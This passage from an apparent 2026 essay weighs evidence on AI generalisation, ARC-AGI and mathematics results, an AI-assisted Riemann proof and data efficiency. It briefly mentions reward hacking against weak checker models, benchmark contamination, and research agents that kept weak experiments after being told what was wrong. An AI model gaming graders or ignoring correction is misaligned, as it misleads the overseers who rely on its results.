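Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. But blind review also has problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that get in. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all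 the same faults appeared. Neither run used GPT-6 Astra, so newer agents may do better.

OpenAI's researchers described a similar division of labour, with some signs of change. Those who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, the pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety still attributed all their main ideas to people. When OpenAI announced two months earlier that it had an "automated research intern", its first report titled *Research acceleration* (2026) defined this as a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction.

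The time horizon therefore measures the ability to complete long tasks that somebody else has specified, so "open-ended capability" is the wrong name for it. The evidence suggests that this ability is growing fast, but that agents do much worse when they have to judge what is worth doing. Epoch AI found the same imbalance in its benchmarks, with faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

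Developers can try to extend reinforcement learning to other subjects by having a second model check each answer against a list of things a good answer should include. The method then depends on how well the second model judges. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A checker with those weaknesses would reward some bad work, and the model in training would learn to produce more of it.

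## Can these systems solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

Pretraining and reinforcement learning both make a model better at problems that resemble the ones it trained on. Critics have long argued that neural networks of any size fail outside the range of their training data. If they are right, scaling helps only by widening that range, and models will keep failing at problems unlike any they trained on.

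Gary Marcus made this case in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) with a small experiment. He trained networks to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which end in 0. A trained network correctly returned 1010 when given 1010, but returned 1110 when given the odd number 1111. People who see the same examples expect 1111.

The network made this mistake because gradient descent changes a parameter in proportion to the input it multiplies. The last input digit was always 0 in training, so the parameters attached to it kept their random starting values. Each output digit also had its own parameters, and because the last output digit was always 0 too, the network learned to produce 0 there whatever the input. A transformer avoids this particular problem because it uses the same parameters at every position. But Marcus's larger worry was that a network can fit every example without finding the rule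 behind them, and the transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's laws did much the same.

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, distinguishes degrees of generalisation. A spam filter that handles new emails of a familiar kind shows *local* generalisation. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would show *broad* generalisation, because it would have to handle situations new to it and unforeseen by its developers. He includes the developers because they may have built in the answer to a problem that is new to the system.

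### Where does the training data end?

The simplest definition treats each training example as a point in space and asks whether a new example lies among the old ones. It doesn't work for language models. Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun pointed out in 2021 that in a space of more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the region that the old points enclose. They cite a theorem about random points in a ball of d dimensions, which says that you need roughly

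$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

of them before a new one is likely to land inside. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion points, and for 1,000 it is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. By this definition, neural networks work outside their training data nearly all the time, and the objection is false.

Exact wording is also a poor test of whether a problem is new, since most long sentences have never been written before. The critics need a definition in which a problem is new if solving it takes a method that the training data doesn't demonstrate. To apply that definition, you would have to search trillions of tokens for the method, and the leading developers keep their data secret.

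Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2023) got around the secrecy by asking GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure is the same. GPT-4's performance evidently depended on familiarity, but it declined gradually as the material became rarer, which makes it hard to say at what point a problem counts as unlike the training data.

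### Three famous failures

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the *reversal curse*, in which a language model trained on a fact stated in one order often fails to recall it in the other. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed a piece called "Abyssal Melodies". When the training text put the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description 97% of the time. When the text put the name first, it almost never could. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

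This happens because learning to predict the next token raises the probability of the title after the name, but not of the name after the title. Models can still easily reverse a fact that is in their input. Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta (2024) largely removed the problem by also training on reversed text, and Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reduced it by having a model write out what its training documents imply and adding that to the data. Berglund found the curse in models of every size he tried, so it probably persists in 2026 wherever a fact appears in the training data in only one direction, though a model with a search engine can usually avoid it.

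*GSM-Symbolic*, by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024), tested whether models had memorised a popular set of school maths problems. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, and their scores varied from one set of 100 to the next. Desi Ivanova and colleagues (2025) replied that much of this variation was due to chance. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions will have a standard deviation of 3 points, so two sets can easily differ by 6.

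A second test in the same paper is harder to dismiss. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. Irrelevant remarks like this cut one small model's score by 65 points. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model in the study, lost 17.5 points, so training in reasoning seems to have reduced the problem considerably but not eliminated it.

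The third study, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), received the most attention. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that could be made harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well on small stacks, but as discs were added, their success rate fell to zero. Beyond that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure made little difference.

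Alex Lawsen raised two objections in a reply that listed the model Claude Opus as co-author. First, the solution with 15 discs has 32,767 moves, too many for the models to write out within their output limits, and some models had written that they were cutting the list short. Second, some of the river-crossing puzzles, those with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, had no solution, yet the study counted them as failures by the models. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but the point about impossible puzzles was right. When Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only solvable crossings, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

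They also found that the Tower of Hanoi still defeated the models at around eight discs, which is only 255 moves, so the output limit can't be the whole explanation. Small errors probably account for much of the rest. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of getting each move right and never notices a mistake:

| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
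| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model can therefore have learned the rule and still appear unable to solve longer puzzles. Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves, by splitting the work into single steps and having copies of a small model vote on each one. The original study had found a real weakness in carrying out long procedures, which is different from being unable to reason.

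### Puzzles made to be unfamiliar

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, is the best-known attempt to test directly whether a system can solve unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In one of the published puzzles, a 3-by-3 grid becomes a 9-by-9 grid. Each coloured square becomes a copy of the original grid, and each black square becomes an empty 3-by-3 block. To solve it, you have to notice that the original grid is both the pattern to copy and the plan for where the copies go. Outside knowledge doesn't help much. The test puzzles use different rules from the published ones.

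| Version | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3: 0% | o3 preview, December 2024: 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3: about 3% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026: 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.5% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 62.7% |

Language models scored poorly on the first version of ARC-AGI for five years, even as they grew thousands of times larger. This was good evidence that scaling up pretraining alone wasn't enough to solve its puzzles. Scores rose once models learned to reason at length, and models did well on the second version, which combines several rules in one puzzle, within a year of its release.

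The third version replaced the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for finishing a level is the square of the ratio of a human player's actions to the model's, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The scores of under 1% in March therefore don't mean that models failed to finish 99% of the levels. Still, people can solve all of the games, and the models did far worse. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

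On the same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, also gave Astra a score of 99.9%. The scores differ because the two tests used different *harnesses*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The 62.7% score came from the standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike, and the foundation considers it the fair figure for comparing developers. The 99.9% score came from a harness that let Astra use OpenAI's own features for managing its context, meaning what it keeps from earlier in a long session. Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, so 300 moves produce more than a million numbers, and a model that loses track of the first level may have to rediscover the rules on the third. Astra's parameters were the same in both tests, so most of the points it lost with the standard harness seem to reflect difficulty in keeping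 track of a game rather than in working it out.

### Is practice cheating?

Developers now know what ARC puzzles look like and train for them. OpenAI included most of the public training puzzles in o3's training. In late 2025 the foundation noticed that a Gemini model used ARC's private code for the colours in its written reasoning, although the test had not mentioned that code.

Targeted practice can help a model score well on a puzzle test without giving it general ability. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) has only 7 million parameters, has no language ability and was trained almost entirely on ARC-AGI puzzles. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, far above GPT-4o, but only 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

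Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores give another reason for doubt. The model scored 98% on the first version and 77% on the second, but 0.4% on the third. A person that good at the grid puzzles would not be helpless at the games. On Chollet's view, the developers had prepared the model for one kind of problem, and that preparation did not help with a different kind.

On the other hand, the hidden puzzles within each version differ from one another, so a model can't look up the answers however much it practices. People also improve at intelligence tests with practice. The best evidence for general learning would be a high score on a new version from a model finished before that version was announced, but so far scores on each new version have started near zero. The time scores take to recover has fallen from five years to under six months. Some of that is because developers are paying more attention,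 but if a general system can learn any well-defined family of tasks within months, that is nearly all the moderate version of the scaling hypothesis requires. Such a system would still fit Chollet's definition poorly, because people learn the games in minutes.

### Problems without a published answer

Open problems in mathematics are a second test, because a model can't copy a solution that doesn't exist yet. The test works only if the problem really is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact it had found existing papers with the solutions, which the person who maintains a list of Erdős's problems hadn't known about. This was useful, but it didn't show that GPT-5 could solve the problems itself.

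FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, avoids this by using problems whose answers are known to their writers but unpublished. The best model solved about 5% of them when the benchmark launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and it then solved the last one that no AI had solved. The set was corrected because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the questions, so results on open problems are more convincing.

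AI solutions to open math problems appeared slowly at first, then in quick succession. In December 2025 the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, using techniques from a different part of algebraic geometry than the usual ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, Schmitt labelled every paragraph of his paper as human or AI and linked to the prompts. Few later results have such a clear record of the human and AI contributions.

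Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* lists later results from 2026. In May an OpenAI model settled an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and OpenAI's solution covered a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

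Then, in October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Understanding AI counts 706, while Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* gives 377, so the two evidently count results differently. Many came with proofs in *Lean*, a programming language that lets software check each step. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs and confirming that they were internally consistent, though he doesn't claim to understand them. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. A list of successes also doesn't show the success rate, because it leaves out the problems a model tried and failed to solve.

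### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he developed with an internal version of Claude. Most mathematicians had considered the hypothesis the most important open problem in their field.

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which starts from the sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

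and extends to complex values of s. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the prime numbers can stray from a smooth estimate. If the hypothesis holds, then for every x above 2,657

$$\left|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)\right|<\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

where π(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is the estimate, called the logarithmic integral. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by 38,263. The formula guarantees an error of no more than about 1.1 million, and computers had never found a violation. But no amount of checking individual cases could prove that there wasn't one further on.

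Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper. Even if the software accepts a Lean proof, the statement it proves might differ subtly from the intended one, or the checking program might have a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addressed both problems the next day. Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of those checkers each come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

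unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The checks also covered a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, named after Dirichlet. Some of Sutherland's full rechecks were still running on 22 November, as menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* notes. By the end of the month, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, people had raised minor technical points but nobody had documented a serious error.

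That is stronger evidence of correctness than most published theorems have. The Clay Institute, however, will consider a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

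### How much did people contribute?

Alpöge chose the problem and the starting point. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he adapted Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, then found a way to imitate the technique with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be, and much of what followed. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me".

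He also admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out. So he supplied the direction, and the model supplied a large share of the mathematics, including steps he couldn't have supplied himself. Earlier AI work also mattered. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, summarises the timeline in Alpöge's note, which begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced and released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker statement that still rules out zeros in part of the region where they might have been.

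The account of who did what deserves more caution than the proof, because Lean can check the proof but not how it was found. The account comes mainly from an Anthropic employee, and Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* points out that the company had held the largest stock-market flotation in history the day before. menow.fr found no procedure in the published documents that an ordinary Claude user could follow to reproduce the result, so outsiders can't tell how far the model would have got with a less expert partner, or alone.

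### Was it new mathematics?

At first hardly anyone could say, because the proof was unreadable. Alpöge claimed that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real figure at about 60,000. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Brian Conrad, a number theorist, criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, as saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the work.

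The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something people can't understand isn't a proof at all. This is a serious argument about the purpose of mathematics, but it doesn't bear much on whether a model can solve an unfamiliar problem, since the answer was correct and nobody had found it before.

People have also made quick progress in understanding the proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut it to 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then explained the argument in 15 steps. Root.cz describes the proof as constructing objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but can't themselves be very large. Ordinary whole numbers show why this conflict is useful, since any nonzero one divisible by a million must be at least a million. On 2 December Olga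 Holtz of Berkeley published the central logic in six pages, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador, who stresses that he isn't a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through chess moves and says that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. If he is right, a weaker form of the strict objection survives, because every technique was in the training data and only the combination was new. But Tao had said in March that the problem would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Rubinstein's explanation ties the distribution of primes to elliptic curves and theta functions in a way that surprised specialists, which sounds a lot like such a connection. Most human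 mathematicians also work by recombining what they have learned, and few critics would call that a failure to generalise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, argues that this result can't be explained by choosing problems that happen to be easy for AI, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. He expects the same methods to work for anything with a definite test. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skill might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so models could settle the hardest problems in number theory but struggle to plan a wedding.

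Yudkowsky's condition that there be a definite test seems to be the important one. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could write all the code for an AI research project, but they chose weak experiments and stuck with them after being told what was wrong. For the zeta function, by contrast, Riemann had chosen the question in 1859, and Lean could check the answer.

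## Does it matter that they need so much data and stop learning after training?

People usually get much better at a new job over the first few months, but a language model doesn't, because its parameters stay fixed once the developer releases it. Whatever it picks up from its input is lost when the conversation ends, unless other software saves it. It has also trained on far more text than anybody could read. The two objections are linked, since a system that needs thousands of examples to learn something can't learn much from the few that a working day provides.

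### Counting the data in a childhood

Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of waking hours, that comes to roughly 200 million words or tokens. He estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

Yann LeCun counts visual data instead. According to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, he says a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the eyes sent the brain about 2 megabytes a second. He compares this with a model trained on 20 trillion tokens of about three bytes each.

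| | Patel | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 × 10⁸ tokens by adulthood | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes by age four |
| Model | at least 10¹³ tokens | 6 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Which gets more? | the model, by at least 50,000 times | the child, by about two times |

Patel estimates that models are extremely inefficient learners, so he wants a system that learns more from each example. LeCun estimates that children also need a huge amount of data, but that most of it isn't text, so he wants a system that can learn from video.

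LeCun's ratio depends heavily on how much information each optic nerve fibre carries. An older version, described in *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), assumed 10 bytes a second per fibre and gave the child 50 times as much data as the largest models. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong essay, cites guinea pig measurements that suggest about 10 bits a second. LeCun's newer figure works out at one byte, or 8 bits, a second, so it looks reasonable.

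Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though. A child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in about 7 gigabytes by this count and learns almost nothing. LeCun replies, correctly, that redundancy helps a system that learns by predicting one part of its input from another, because pure noise can't be predicted. But a billion repetitions of ABACABAD are perfectly predictable and contain only one pattern to learn.

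People born blind are a better test, because they miss nearly all the data in LeCun's calculation yet are just as intelligent as everyone else. Marina Bedny and colleagues (2019) found that blind and sighted people agreed closely about which verbs of seeing and shining, such as "peek" and "sparkle", were similar in meaning. Large amounts of visual data therefore can't be necessary for general intelligence. But blind children still touch things, move about and talk to people who respond to them, so it doesn't follow that text alone is enough.

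Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This argument is less convincing, because sign languages are complete languages and a deaf child with signing parents gets plenty of language. Deaf children who get little signed or spoken language in their early years often have lasting language difficulties.

Patel also tries counting input from all the senses, which raises a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. The model, at LeCun's figure of 20 trillion, would still have about a hundred to two thousand times as much. Some of that extra data gives the model knowledge no person has, such as dozens of languages and the documentation for thousands of programs, so the gap for any one skill may be smaller.

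### Does evolution explain the gap?

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a new model starts with random parameters. Perhaps pretraining only makes up for that head start.

Patel replies that the human genome is too small to contain anything like a trained model. Its 3 billion or so base pairs would fit in about 0.75 gigabytes at two bits each, while GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes. He thinks evolution found good settings for learning, and perhaps good goals for it, but most learning still happens after birth.

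The LessWrong essay argues that much of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent more than 15 years learning about objects, distances and other people. The essay cites an experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018), who redrew a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize the ladders, monsters and keys. Players finished the original in under two minutes but took more than 20 to finish the redrawn version. They evidently rely on what they already know, although the experiment can't separate innate knowledge from learned knowledge.

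Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI in mind, raised a good objection in the comments. If earlier experience were the whole explanation, a developer could let a general learning program explore virtual worlds and watch videos for the equivalent of 18 years, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. No existing program can do this. The essay's author gives a 60% chance that a very large model could learn to drive from about two years of varied driving, but a car's computer couldn't hold a model that large.

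The brain's size may also help, since larger models need less data to reach a given loss. It has over 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, and Patel puts leading models at around 5 trillion parameters. Hoffmann's formula limits how much size alone can do. When a developer divides compute between size and data in the best way, the formula makes the penalty for size β/α times the penalty for data. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so it could reach the same loss with less data by a factor of

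$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is 8.5 with the original constants and 7.0 with the corrected ones. Patel says about 10, and concludes that people must be on a different curve. That conclusion is probably right, but the formula describes models that see each piece of text about once, so a different way of training could have a different curve too.

### Training on a child's share of words

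The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best model they can on 100 million words or fewer. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) describes a smaller category limited to 10 million words. The standard training text includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and an encyclopedia in simple English.

In the first year, the best entries outperformed some leading large models on tests of grammar and language understanding. The number of words a child encounters therefore seems to be enough for a neural network to learn a good deal of English grammar, but it isn't enough for everything else that large models can do.

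The most popular approach has been to imitate a child's education by starting with easy text and moving on to harder text, but it hasn't worked especially well. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes to the network's design or training objective were more effective. Learning from pictures has been disappointing too. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) notes that no entry trained on text and images beat the organisers' baseline models, and that none allowed to interact with a larger model beat the best ones trained on text alone. The results with pictures are only weak evidence against LeCun, because captioned pictures are very unlike a child's view of a room.

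The most important finding was that models trained on so little text don't develop robust in-context learning. The organisers concluded this after looking into testing models with prompts alone, without training them further on each task. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the parts of a network needed for in-context learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. So when a large model picks up a new task from three examples, it is using an ability that took far more text to develop than a child ever gets.

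Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens, coincidentally Patel's figure for a childhood, if compute were free. The usual approach soon stopped working. With too many parameters or too many passes over the text, models began to memorise it, and their loss on new text rose. Two changes helped:

- They used much stronger *weight decay*, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so makes memorising harder. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the standard one.
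- They trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their scores for each token. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

They estimated that, with both changes and unlimited compute, the model would need 5.17 times less data to match the best result of the usual method. When they trained an existing model further on mathematical text, the reduction was 17.5-fold. They also trained one small model to copy a group of eight. It kept 83% of the group's advantage, so users wouldn't have to run all eight.

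The LessWrong essay describes two more studies that made training more efficient. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pairs of related documents, then had it write new documents from old ones. Adding these to the original text produced up to about 60% of the improvement from having 20 times as much real text. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on patterns produced by simple random rules, with no language in them. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

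A fivefold saving helps a developer who is short of text, but it only narrows a 100,000-fold gap to about 20,000-fold. There may be many more savings to find, because few people had a reason to look. In *More learning, less data*, the researcher Albert Gu says the field knew about the gap and ignored it because scaling worked so well.

### One skill at a time

Patel thinks developers have improved models mainly by adding more and better data, with little improvement in how efficiently the models learn from it. Much of the new data comes from experts hired by companies such as Mercor and Surge to demonstrate particular skills. These companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings or draft market research. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of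 times during reinforcement learning.

As evidence, he points out that openly available models are only about four months behind the best private ones. Rivals can train on a leading model's answers but can't see its design or training settings, so he infers that data must matter most. This doesn't fully follow, because a model's answers also reflect everything else that made it good. But the experiments described earlier also suggest that data matters more, since better data saved more compute than better training recipes did.

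In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun makes the related complaint that paying experts to supply answers becomes absurdly expensive as the range of questions grows, and that some unusual questions are always missed. A model that seemed brilliant can then get something basic wrong when asked one of them.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, also from 2026, Patel asks why models had been slower to learn to use ordinary websites and applications than to write programs. Success is easy to check on a website too, for example by seeing whether the right item was ordered. His explanation is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning a developer can run many attempts at once from an identical starting point. A thousand agents can work on a thousand copies of the same program, but if they all practised on Amazon's checkout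 page, Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites, but this takes a lot of labour.

He allows for other causes, including a shortage of good training data with images. His explanation fits the fast progress on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. The tasks are repeatable because they run on virtual machines, which developers can reset and copy. Anthropic's models went from about 15% in October 2024 to 61% in September 2025, partly on a corrected version of the test, where people score about 72%.

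Patel expects AI to get good enough at programming to build the imitation websites itself, so computer use may not be a problem for long. But each attempt at running a business or an election campaign takes months or years, and the circumstances never repeat. Nobody can rerun Lyndon Johnson's 1948 Senate campaign a thousand times to find out which of his decisions won it. People learn such things from a few attempts, but a system that needs thousands may never get that many.

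### Does inefficiency matter if everyone shares the cost?

A developer pays for training once and can then run as many copies of the model as it has chips for. Suppose teaching a model a skill costs $10 million. If customers use the skill 100 million times, the training costs ten cents per use, and it hardly matters that a person would have learned the skill from one textbook. If only one factory needs the skill and uses it 1,000 times, the training costs $10,000 per use.

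Patel accepts this argument for common tasks and thinks the AI companies' revenue supports it. The argument fails for skills that are rare, change quickly or depend on one employer's internal practices, and most jobs require some of these skills. He is willing to bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, although programming is the work models have been trained on most.

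Developers hope they won't have to teach every skill separately. If a model trains on millions of varied tasks, it might become so good at learning from its input that it can learn the remaining skills while in use. Training would adjust the parameters slowly and at great expense, and the model would then learn quickly within each session. Patel calls it an open question whether training on short, repeatable tasks will generalise that far. The moderate version of the scaling hypothesis more or less depends on this generalisation.

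### Why not just keep training the model?

Developers could keep adjusting a model's parameters after release, but when a neural network learns something new, it tends to lose what it learned before. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 by teaching a network to add one to single digits and then to add two. It learned the second set easily but soon got the first set wrong.

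A network with two parameters can show why learning something new can damage what was learned before. Suppose it multiplies its two inputs by w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Both parameters start at 1, so it correctly gives 2 for the inputs (1, 1). Training it to give 3 for (1, 0) then raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second input is zero and w₂ gets no gradient. The network now gets the new case right but gives 4 for the old one. Setting w₁ to 3 and w₂ to −1 would have satisfied both, but training on the new example alone can't change w₂.

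Mixing in old examples fixes the toy network and also helps real ones. Adam Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) trained language models on new collections of text while replaying some of the old text, and the models did about as well as ones retrained from scratch. But they had billions of new tokens to train on, while a model in use might see an important fact only once.

Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT (2025) measured how little a model learns from a single passage. A model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered 32.7% of questions about passages it had not seen. Training it on the passages raised this only to 33.5%. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write study notes, rewarding notes that led to better answers after further training. With these notes, the score rose to 47.0%. After a series of such updates, though, the model began to forget the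 earlier passages.

Several groups have tried to reduce the forgetting itself. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta (2025) gave a model a large table of memory entries and updated only those that the new facts used unusually heavily. All the methods they compared learned the new facts equally well, but they did very different amounts of damage to the model's score on older general-knowledge questions:

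| Method | Fall in score on old questions |
|---|---|
| Training all the parameters | 89% |
| Training small added matrices (LoRA) | 71% |
| Training selected memory entries | 11% |

Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on other people's answers, because it keeps the model closer to what it would already have written. In 2026 they applied this finding in a method where the model answers with an example in its input, then trains a copy of itself to answer the same way without the example. With this method, one model could learn several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. All these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones and lasted far less than a working year.

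Patel complains that laboratories use 30% to 50% of their compute to serve users, which does almost nothing to improve the model. But some companies do train their models on how people use them. Cursor, which makes programming software, said in 2025 that it was retraining its model for suggesting code several times a day, based on whether users accepted the suggestions. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. This works because Cursor gets hundreds of millions of requests a day, so the model still needs a huge amount of feedback to learn. Frequent updates also carry risks. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of releasing it, after users got it to post abuse.

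### Could a longer input do the same job?

People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. At Patel's 2,000 words an hour, six months of eight-hour days is about 2 million words, or 2.7 million tokens. Several leading models already accept about a million tokens of input. If that limit keeps rising, a model could keep its whole working history in its input.

Memory is one obstacle, because the model has to store keys and values for every earlier token. For Llama 3.1 405B, these take about half a megabyte per token, so six months would need about 1.4 terabytes for each user, more than the 0.8 terabytes for the model itself. Newer designs need much less. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 70 kilobytes per token, which would reduce the total to 0.19 terabytes, though screenshots and the model's own reasoning would increase it.

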